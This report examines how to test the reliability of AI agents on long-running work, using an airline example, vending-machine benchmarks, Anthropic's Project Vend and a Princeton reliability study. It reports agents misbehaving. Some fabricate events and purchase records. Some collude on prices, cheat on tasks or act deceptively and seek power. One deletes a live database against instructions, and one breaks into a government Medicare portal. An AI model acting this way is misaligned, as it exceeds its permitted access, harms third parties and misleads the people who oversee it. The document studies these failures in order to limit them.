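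These models are now old, and two follow-ups from 2026 give little evidence of how the leading ones would perform. *Found in Conversation* (2026) tries to fix the problem through training, but only in five small models from 2024. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) applies the method to questions that need several linked facts. The original way of splitting instructions did not work there because the clues depended on one another, so the researchers had to reveal each clue after the ones it depended on. A careless split can change the question and wrongly make a model look forgetful.

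*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tests a related problem on stronger models. It had 19 models make long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted 25% of the content on average. Tools did not help, and larger documents and irrelevant files made the damage worse. The damage came from a few severe errors rather than a steady loss of 1.4% per interaction, which would have produced the same total. A tester who inspected one edit might well have found nothing wrong. The result matters for agents with memory because their notes are also documents that they edit repeatedly.

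### A simulated vending business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents by having them run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers on the web, orders by email and sets prices, while a second agent stocks the machine and collects the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours and used about 25 million tokens. The scaffold gave the model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so the agent also had three kinds of storage for notes.

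Each model had five runs. The table compares three of them with one person, who played for five hours without preparation.

| | Average final net worth | Worst final net worth | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best average, but it increased its net worth in only three of the five runs. The person did only one run, so it's unclear how much human results vary, though Backlund and Petersson expect them to vary much less.

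The breakdowns usually began with a small misreading. A supplier's email gave an arrival date, and the agent tried to stock the goods that morning, before they had arrived. After this mistake, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the $2 fee it was still being charged to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action, at one second's notice, over goods that had in fact arrived. o3-mini began describing its tool calls in ordinary text instead of making them, and made no tool calls for about 1,300 messages. Few runs recovered. In one that did, Gemini 2.0 Flash connected the date on a delivery email with its failed attempt to restock, and started selling again.

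### Whether full context windows caused the failures

Backlund and Petersson compared the day on which each model stopped selling with the day on which its history reached the 30,000-token limit. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after reaching the limit, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before reaching it. Across nine models, the correlation between the two days was only 0.167. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse. The researchers concluded that growing input alone could not explain the failures.

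The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because the result depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and would not fill its memory until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even a correlation that high would not prove that full memory causes failure, since an agent that does more each day reaches both full memory and failure in fewer days.

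The timing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's late failures is better evidence. It rules out growing input as the cause, but not forgetting. Once the history reaches its limit, the input stops growing and the scaffold starts deleting the oldest messages. The model wrote a long summary every day, which might have prevented forgetting, but it never retrieved one.

### Later versions and current results

Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final money balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. The test is still unusually long. A slide from a talk by Petersson, reproduced by AI Engineer (2026), lists 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2 and at most 175 for the other benchmarks shown.

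In a competitive version, each agent runs its own vending machine and can email its rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. This balance is not directly comparable with the $63,000 because rivals take some of the sales.

The agents in that test also coordinated their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in several Claude models, with Fable 5 worse than Opus 4.8. An agent can therefore stay organised for a simulated year and still behave in ways its owner would forbid, and the final balance doesn't reveal this. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test, makes a similar point about failures and cites work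 that traces gains and losses to individual actions.

### A real shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent called Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a real shop for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge and some baskets in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, ordered goods and answered customers on Slack, while staff from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

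The shop lost money. Claudius passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when almost every customer was staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

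Claudius also recorded events that never happened. One afternoon it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. The episode ended after Claudius wrote a note about a meeting with Anthropic's security team that also never took place. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

A second report, also titled *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025), covers a longer phase in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius now had customer records, a web browser, reminders and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was a procedure that made Claudius research the price and delivery time before quoting either.

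A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the number of refunds tripled. The chief executive also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

The two phases don't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic altered the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period. The customers, who were employees, had also grown tired of pressing for discounts.

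In late 2025, the Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried both versions of the agent over three weeks, according to Joanna Stern's account, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The older version cut every price to zero, gave away a PlayStation and ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The newer one resisted for a while, but it also made everything free after a reporter produced forged minutes of a board meeting. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that its context window may have filled up. The forgery could also explain the failure, and to tell which was responsible, they would have needed to show the same documents to an agent with a short history.

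Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop. Luna hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Petersson doubts people could now run the office vending machine much better than the agent does. He has an obvious interest in that view, and the article gives no sales figures to support it.

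The same article describes a trial that went less well. About 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to another Andon Labs agent, which lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. An airline agent with the same fault could wrongly record a passenger as rebooked and never look at the case again.

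### A test procedure for continuous work

The airline can look for these failures before its self-starting agent deals with real passengers. For this, it needs a copy of the booking system that simulates weeks in hours, and a five-part procedure.

1. Run the agent for the full length several times. The airline might use ten simulated months with different sequences of cancellations, and report every result, including the worst. Ten months without a breakdown would still be compatible with a breakdown in about one month in four, so a clean result is only a start.

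2. Save the whole state every night, including the database, the notes and the context window. If a run goes wrong in week three, testers can restart it several times from earlier nights and find the point after which it usually fails. They can then correct one suspicious note and restart again. If most of the new runs succeed, the note probably caused the failure.

3. Plant changes of fact. On day 10, for instance, the airline could shorten the period for claiming a refund, but only for tickets sold from then on. Testers should ask about both kinds of ticket on day 11 and again on day 25. An agent may learn the new rule and forget it, as Claudius did with discounts, or apply it to passengers whom the old rule still covers.

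4. Check each stage of memory separately. Testers should ask whether the agent wrote the fact down, whether the note was correct, whether the agent retrieved it when it mattered, and whether it then acted on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unread summaries would fail at the third stage, and the Fortune agent's false purchase records at the second. Comparing the notes with the database every night would catch many false records without a model's judgement.

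5. Repeat the tests after any change to the model, the tools or the instructions. Vinay warns that a new model version can break behaviour that used to be stable. Testers should start the new version from the same saved states as the old one, and also from an empty memory, because notes that suited the old model may mislead the new one.

### Telling drift from a changed environment

Suppose the agent handles 92% of cancellations correctly on day 1 and 75% on day 30. It may have drifted, meaning that its accumulated history has made it worse. But a storm may have made the cancellations harder, or the provider may have changed the model. An evaluator can't identify the cause from the success rate alone.

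Three tests on day 30 use a "fresh" agent, which has the same model and tools as the running one but none of its history. For current cases, people give the fresh agent short notes that they have checked against the database, so that missing facts don't put it at a disadvantage. The results here are invented.

| Test on day 30 | Success |
|---|---|
| Fresh agent, day 1 cases and a saved copy of the day 1 database | 92% |
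| Fresh agent with checked notes, day 30 cases | 84% |
| Running agent with its own history, day 30 cases | 75% |

The first result matches the original score, so the model and tools have probably not changed in a way that matters. The fresh agent scores eight points lower on the current cases because the environment has changed. The running agent scores another nine points lower on the same cases because of drift. Each running agent should get its own copy of the database, as in any repeated test.

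Each test would need about 300 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point gap, if the cases were independent. They aren't fully independent, because the running agent uses the same notes in all of them, and a single bad note could account for the whole gap. The airline should repeat the comparison with the agents from its other simulated months. If only one of the ten agents has drifted, the airline can look for the faulty note. If most have, the fault more likely lies in how the agent keeps and uses its notes, and correcting individual notes won't help for long.

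## Comparing gains in reliability with gains in capability

An airline whose agent is too erratic could redesign it or wait for a better model, but waiting makes sense only if reliability improves along with capability. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether it does by applying their reliability measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, whose tasks involve web browsing and files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. Over those 24 months, accuracy (their term for the average success rate) rose steadily, while overall reliability improved only a little.

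The finding has held through several changes to the study. *New Paper*, the team's summary of an earlier version, described the same pattern over 18 months. The researchers have since corrected their consistency formula, closed the leaks in GAIA and added four newer models. Princeton HAL reports that all four improved noticeably in accuracy, but that two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

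### Results for individual models

Two generations of Google's Gemini Pro illustrate the pattern. According to Princeton University's *Provider*, a page of results for Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 71.8% of τ-bench runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 82.1%, while overall reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.86. On GAIA, accuracy rose much more, from 52.5% to 76.2%, but reliability rose from 0.78 to 0.82. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier in τ-bench because the agent has a fixed set of tools, whereas on GAIA it must deal with the open web. They add that other differences, such as difficulty, may also matter.

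The table gives averages over both tests for seven of the 15 models. Overall reliability is the mean of the three columns before it.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
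| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

Consistency barely changes down the table, although accuracy rises almost fivefold. Some models are much less consistent on one test than on the other. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA. Its outcome consistency on GAIA, which measures only whether repeated runs agree on success or failure, was 0.60. This means that on between 41% and 63% of the tasks, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

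Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but take them in a different order. Their costs also varied, especially on GAIA's harder tasks, where the Gemini models and many of the Claude models took far more actions than on easy ones.

Calibration improved clearly. On τ-bench, the calibration score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Discrimination, the ability to tell good runs from bad ones, rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on the same tasks. On GAIA, discrimination fell from 0.80 to 0.76, and it showed no clear improvement across all 15 models. An airline could therefore find that a new model estimates its overall success rate better but is no better at picking out the requests a clerk should check.

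Princeton HAL shows that 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal success rate on GAIA when the researchers injected tool faults. The exception, GPT-5.2, kept 62%. Rewording the instructions had a more varied effect, with scores from 0.66 to 1.00. Most leading models handled rewording better on τ-bench than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline request leads to a narrow set of valid tool calls however the customer words it, while a GAIA agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a completely different search.

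Rule violations on τ-bench fell sharply. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of runs, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5 and 3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Overall reliability excludes violations, so the headline comparison omits one of the largest improvements.

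### Why weak models can look consistent

Rabanser and colleagues report that small models are often as consistent as large ones, or more so. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.1% accuracy with a consistency score of 0.72, and Claude 3 Haiku had the same consistency score with 16.7% accuracy. Another agent, with 27.6% accuracy, scored 0.76 for consistency. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

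Arithmetic could explain part of this. An agent that succeeds half the time can have an outcome consistency as low as 0, but one that almost always fails can't, because most of its runs end the same way. For an agent with accuracy a, the lowest possible outcome consistency is (2a − 1)², which occurs when its chance of success is the same on every task. On GAIA, this minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku, which has 12.9% accuracy, and 0.07 for GPT-5.5, which has 62.8%.

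τ-bench allows a fairer comparison of the same two models. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in 20.5% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 79.5%. These rates are equally far from 50%, so both models have the same minimum possible outcome consistency, 0.35. GPT-5.5, the stronger model, was slightly more consistent, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.76 for Claude 3 Haiku.

The difference is also less certain than it looks. The paper specifies five runs per task, but these τ-bench figures fit three. GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks run three times), and no number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) rounds to 79.5%. With three runs per task, the consistency scores imply that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. A gap of one or two tasks is too small to rank the models or to show that model size makes no difference.

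Published consistency scores have also risen for reasons unrelated to the models. An older version of Princeton HAL's τ-bench page, which used the faulty formula, listed outcome consistency between 0.31 and 0.77. The corrected scores for the seven models in the table range from 0.66 to 0.86. Using fewer runs would also have raised the scores, because agents look more consistent over a small number of runs. Even so, an agent that gives mixed results on five of 26 airline tasks within three attempts is far from dependable.

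### How the method affects the gap

Accuracy and reliability are on different scales, so a steep line on the accuracy chart and a shallow one on the reliability chart don't prove that reliability is lagging. A rough way to compare them is by how much each has closed its gap to a perfect score. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the failure rate fell by about three quarters, from 83.3% to 20%, while the shortfall in overall reliability fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. By this measure, reliability has still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than the charts suggest.

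The gap differs between parts of the score. The shortfall fell by two thirds in predictability, by more than half in robustness, and by less than a fifth in consistency. The evidence that reliability lags therefore comes mostly from consistency.

Giving the three parts equal weight hides this. Gemini 3.5 Flash's overall score is 0.16 higher than Claude 3 Haiku's, and predictability accounts for 0.13 of that difference. Predictability is measured by the Brier score, which improves when accuracy alone improves. Gemini 3.5 Flash's predictability score was among the highest, even though its discrimination was barely better than guessing, at 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on τ-bench.

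The same problem affects the relationship between accuracy and reliability across all 15 agents on the tracker. The correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92. For the components of reliability, the correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. More accurate agents tend to be more reliable on the overall measure largely because it includes predictability, which rises with accuracy.

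Scores near the maximum, by contrast, may make progress look slower than it is, and could also hide weaknesses. Most agents already scored close to 1 for tool faults and changed data formats, so a newer model had almost no room to improve. Rabanser and colleagues say they tested only some of the changes that agents meet in practice, and that harder ones, such as a new version of a tool or a reorganised database, might again reveal differences between the models.

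The temperature setting could also bias the comparison over time. The researchers set it to zero to remove one source of randomness, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so those models ran with their providers' defaults. Newer models are more likely to be reasoning models, so this may be part of why they look less consistent than older ones. The bias may be small, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature zero did not narrow the spread of scores on programming tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also note that an airline may need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy, in which case its agent could be less reliable than the study suggests.

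The reliability study also used only one scaffold per benchmark. The same Princeton group's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, when the team replaced its own scaffold with one that used Claude Code. Because of this change and some grading corrections, the team declared the benchmark solved. Scaffolds written for older models could hold newer ones back in the reliability study too, but measuring the effect would require rerunning the study with other scaffolds. Rabanser and colleagues plan to do this with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

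None of these problems overturns the finding about consistency, but they make the single overall score a poor basis for deciding whether to wait for the next model. The airline would learn more from the score's separate parts.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

A sceptic could accept all these results and still argue that there is no reason to measure reliability separately, because models will become reliable if they keep improving. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating 100% confidence.

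Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only when accuracy is perfect. Models are far from perfect on realistic tests, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can differ as much as the steady and erratic agents in the earlier example. An agent can also have high accuracy on a test and do much worse when somebody rewords the instructions.

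The tracker's data give this reply some support. Two agents had nearly the same accuracy, 49.9% and 50.3%, but their outcome consistency was 0.67 and 0.55, so the choice between them would matter to an airline. Their overall reliability differed much less, at 0.77 and 0.80, and the agent with less consistent outcomes scored higher.

The sceptic is right that higher accuracy leaves less room for such differences. At 80% average success, the steady agent had a pass^5 of 0.80 and the erratic one 0.33. At 99%, the figures would be 0.99 and 0.95. A capable enough agent would therefore be fairly consistent whatever its pattern of failure.

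The point about harder tests is also weaker for a bounded workflow. Researchers can always write harder tasks, but changing a flight booking may not get much harder from one year to the next. An airline's agent could therefore become capable enough to be consistent long before an agent that does open-ended research. But even if the airline's agent succeeded in 99% of runs, the airline would still need to know what happens in the other 1%. At 100,000 requests a month, that is 1,000 failures, and the average success rate does not show whether they are delayed replies or cancelled holidays.

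### Older evidence and the makeup of errors

The claim that capability and reliability can diverge predates agents. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) tested several generations of models on problems of varying difficulty, including addition, anagrams and science questions. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions got more answers right, but they also declined fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers instead. They still made mistakes on problems that people considered easy, so users could not count on correct answers at any level of difficulty.

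That study supports a gap in predictability, because it examined whether people can tell where a model will fail. It did not test agents with tools, and its newest models date from the GPT-4 period. Rabanser and colleagues' calibration results suggest that this part of the problem has since eased, at least in that recent models are better at estimating how often they will be right.

*The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by Hägele, Gema and colleagues that Anthropic published in 2026, looked more directly at inconsistent errors. It divided errors into bias, the part that stays the same across repeated runs, and variance, the part that changes, and called the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence". An airline agent has low incoherence if it always misreads the same refund rule and high incoherence if it misreads a different rule each time.

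Incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning or took more actions. Larger models were generally more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less. This fits the Princeton finding that consistency has improved slowly, and suggests that incoherence is most likely to persist in long, difficult jobs.

However, incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. Suppose a model's error consists of 0.20 from bias and 0.20 from variance, and its successor cuts these to 0.04 and 0.10. Incoherence rises from 50% to 71%, although the random part of the error has halved. The study is good evidence that greater capability reduces systematic errors faster than random ones in some settings, but a rise in incoherence alone doesn't show that agents have become more erratic.

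### Evidence on the models of late 2026

The newest models in the Princeton study are from the first half of 2026. The study does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models, all of which are considerably stronger. No comparable study has yet tested them with repeated runs, reworded requests and tool faults together, so the evidence about their reliability comes from tests designed for other purposes.

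Capability has risen quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic, reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

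This result doesn't show whether reliability improved as quickly, because the index measures only average success. Still, given a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, the consistency scores of early 2026 may not describe the models available at the end of that year.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker counts how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios, which is closer to the Princeton study's measure of rule violations.

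| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The three strongest models in the table cheated least, which counts against the idea that models are becoming more capable without behaving better. But Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, although both are among the most capable models available. Differences in training may explain more of the variation in cheating than general ability does.

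The rates also can't show a trend, because they compare models at a single point in time and the scenarios have no equivalent from 2024. They don't measure consistency either, since an agent that cheated in every run would be perfectly consistent.

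## Deciding how much autonomy the evidence supports

An agent that handles 95% of requests correctly may be reliable enough to choose seats unsupervised but far too unreliable to cancel trips. The airline therefore has to decide how much autonomy to allow for each kind of action, based on how much harm a mistake would do and how often the agent might make one.

### A failure limit for each kind of action

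One way to set a limit is to find the failure rate at which checking an action starts to pay for itself. Suppose a clerk's review costs r and catches a share q of errors, and each error costs L. If the agent gets the action wrong at rate p, a review saves pqL on average, so it is worthwhile when p is above

r / (qL)

The table applies this to a review that costs $1.50 and catches 80% of errors. The last column gives the number of failure-free test runs needed to bring the 95% upper bound on the failure rate down to the limit.

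| Mistake | Loss per error | Failure limit | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seat | $5 | 37.5% | 7 |
| Wrong refund or cancellation | $200 | 0.94% | About 320 |
| Deleted customer records | $20,000 | 0.0094% | About 32,000 |

The loss should include the harm to the customer as well as to the airline. Even then, the formula gives only the highest error rate that makes financial sense. Passengers would lose patience with an agent that got a third of their seats wrong, so the airline might set a lower limit of 5%.

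The airline should compare each limit with the upper bound on the failure rate from its tests. If the agent gets two refunds wrong in 300 runs, the observed failure rate is 0.67%, below the limit of 0.94%. But the upper bound is about 2.1%, so the tests don't yet support letting the agent pay refunds on its own.

If the upper bound is below the limit, the agent can act independently. If it is above the limit but the failures cluster in requests that the airline can recognise in advance, a clerk can review those requests. Otherwise, a clerk should approve the action every time.

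A customer-service agent doesn't need to delete records, so the airline can leave out any tool that would let it. This is easier than running 32,000 tests to check for deletions.

### Why reversibility matters as much as frequency

The airline can reduce the expected loss from an action by making failures either rarer or cheaper. Suppose the airline holds every cancellation for an hour before releasing the seat. If it can undo 90% of wrong cancellations in that time at a cost of $5 each, and the rest still cost $200, the average error costs

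0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $200 = $24.50

The failure limit rises from 0.94% to 7.7%. The delay therefore cuts the expected loss as much as making the agent's errors eight times rarer would, and it is probably much easier to arrange.

The delay works only if someone notices the mistake in time. A passenger will probably complain if an email shows that the wrong trip was cancelled, but may say nothing about a refund that is too large, so the airline needs its own check on overpayments.

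An agent can also repeat a reversible mistake many times before anyone responds. Undoing one wrong flight change may take a clerk five minutes, but undoing 2,000 would take the clerk about a month. Daily caps on the number of flight changes and the total value of refunds would limit the damage.

### What review costs

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a month. It makes harmful errors in 0.5% of them, at $200 each, and minor errors in 4.5%, at $5 each. Without review, these errors cost the airline 50 × $200 + 450 × $5 = $12,250 a month. As before, a review costs $1.50 and catches 80% of errors.

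| Policy | Cost of reviews | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $12,250 | $12,250 |
| Review everything | $15,000 | $2,450 | $17,450 |
| Review the least confident fifth | $3,000 | $5,390 | $8,390 |
| Review a random fifth | $3,000 | $10,290 | $13,290 |

Reviewing every request costs more than it saves, because the expected loss on an average request is only $1.23. For the third policy, we assume that the 2,000 requests on which the agent is least confident contain 70% of the errors of each kind. The expected loss on each of those requests is $4.29, so they are worth reviewing. 2,000 requests chosen at random would contain only about 20% of the errors, so reviewing them would cost more than it saves.

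The saving depends on how well the agent's confidence separates its errors from its correct answers, and on which errors review catches. To break even, the reviewed fifth of requests must contain about 31% of the errors. But if the least confident fifth contained 70% of the minor errors and only 20% of the harmful ones, the total cost would be $12,390, slightly more than with no review. This could easily happen if the agent had low confidence about seat preferences but high confidence when it misread a refund rule.

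Choosing which requests to review by the type of action may work better. Suppose 500 of the requests are cancellations or large refunds, and 45 of the 50 harmful errors occur among them. Reviewing those 500 would cost $750 and catch 36 harmful errors. The total cost would then be $5,800, even if the clerk caught no minor errors.

In its first month, the airline may still want to review everything. This costs $5,200 more than no review, but it amounts to a 10,000-run test on real requests and shows which requests lead to errors. The airline would have to allow for the fifth of errors that the clerk misses.

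The example leaves out very rare disasters. If one request in 100,000 caused a loss of $500,000, these losses would add an average of $50,000 a month, more than any total in the table. Yet a given month would have a 90% chance of containing no such request, so the airline could review every request for a month without discovering the risk.

### What companies do

Many companies already use some form of selective review. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team that used a language model to judge its agent's work also used human reviewers. The judging model scored its confidence in each response, and experts checked the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the others.

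Unlike the random fifth in the example, the random sample is mainly a way to monitor whether the agent's confidence is still reliable. After the airline's clerk has reviewed the least confident fifth, the other 8,000 requests still contain 150 errors. Checking 400 of these requests at random would cost $600 and find about six errors. That prevents little loss, but a sudden rise to 20 would be a sign that the agent's confidence was no longer a good guide to which requests need review.

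In the same study's survey, 74% of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods relied on people to check the agent's work, and 47% of deployed agents ran for fewer than five steps before a person intervened. Teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. One agent that investigates faults in live systems can only write reports for engineers, and another has the same access rights as the employee using it. Several teams released their agents to their own staff first, because mistakes there did less damage and experts were nearby.

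Some companies would struggle to follow a procedure based on failure limits because they don't measure enough. In a survey of 27 companies with AI products, *AlphaEval* (2026) found that about a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating those products. In 70%, developers did the testing as a side task, and 63% had little confidence that a model update improved their product. Measurement can also be slow. The insurance agent in Pan and colleagues' study gets some of its feedback only when a patient's approval is delayed or money is lost.

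Companies may have become more cautious during 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two VentureBeat surveys about changes to live software and systems. In July, 75% of organisations with autonomous agents let them make some of these changes after automated tests alone, or were building towards it. In August the share was 56%, made up of 32% that already allowed it for specific low-risk agents or changes and 24% that planned to within a year. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

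Such a large change within a month may partly reflect who answered. Each survey drew on a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and the August group of 140 included more people with the final say over AI purchases. Having more of these decision-makers doesn't explain the whole change, because the share also fell among them, from 88% to 61%, but self-selection still could.

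Of the August respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% said at least one agent or language-model feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers during the past year. This suggests that passing an internal test is often not enough to justify removing the reviewer. The 61% is not a failure rate, because a company with one failure among 50 products counts the same as a company whose only product failed.

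### Using a second agent as the reviewer

Using a second agent instead of a clerk to check the first agent's work costs less, and the agent doesn't get bored. Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on an engineering task in *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*. One agent wrote software models of how brain tissue, rubber and pig skin deform under load. An inspector agent read the code and judged whether each model obeyed nine physical constraints, such as giving zero stress when nothing is deformed. If the inspector found a violation, the first agent revised its work. The researchers then checked the finished models numerically.

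| Setup | Sound models, Claude Opus 4.7 | Sound models, Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No inspector | 90% | 47% |
| Inspector | 95% | 60% |
| Inspector with checking software | 93% | 83% |

The gain with Opus is uncertain. There were about 120 models in each group, so the rise from 90% to 95% amounts to about six models and could be due to chance. The Opus inspector also raised many false alarms. When it worked without the checking software, 97% of the models it flagged were sound. False alarms matter little if a flag only sends work back to another agent, but a clerk who had to read 100 flagged refunds to find three wrong ones might soon stop reading carefully.

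The checking software made the biggest difference, at least for the weaker model. Tacke and colleagues had told the inspector to use it only when unsure, and they found that Opus was sometimes wrongly confident and skipped a check it needed. An airline should therefore run its code checks on every refund rather than let the second agent decide when they are needed. A second agent built on the same model as the first may also share its mistakes, as the chief executive in Anthropic's shop did.

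### Two failures that an average would hide

In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues cite it as an example of an agent that had been judged capable in internal assessments. If such an assistant completed 99 jobs and deleted a database on the hundredth, its success rate would be 99%, the same as if its one failure had been a spelling mistake.

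Had the assistant lacked permission to delete live data, its failure to follow instructions would have done far less harm.

In the second case, an agent had more access than its job required. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything.

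Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access, which happened during training and evaluation, and for its response.

OpenAI found the breach in a later review that covered billions of runs. One such breach in a billion runs would change the average success rate by at most a ten-millionth of a percentage point. A grader that checked only the final answer could even have passed the agent for finding the right spending figures.

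The breach also shows that late discovery makes damage harder to limit. It happened on 19 June, OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Until then, the agency had no warning from OpenAI that its portal was vulnerable. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister criticised both the delay and the use of a general government mailbox, and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. The incident also led to a government taskforce and a review of how Australia handles such cases. A severity score based only on the data the agent read would have left out most of these consequences.

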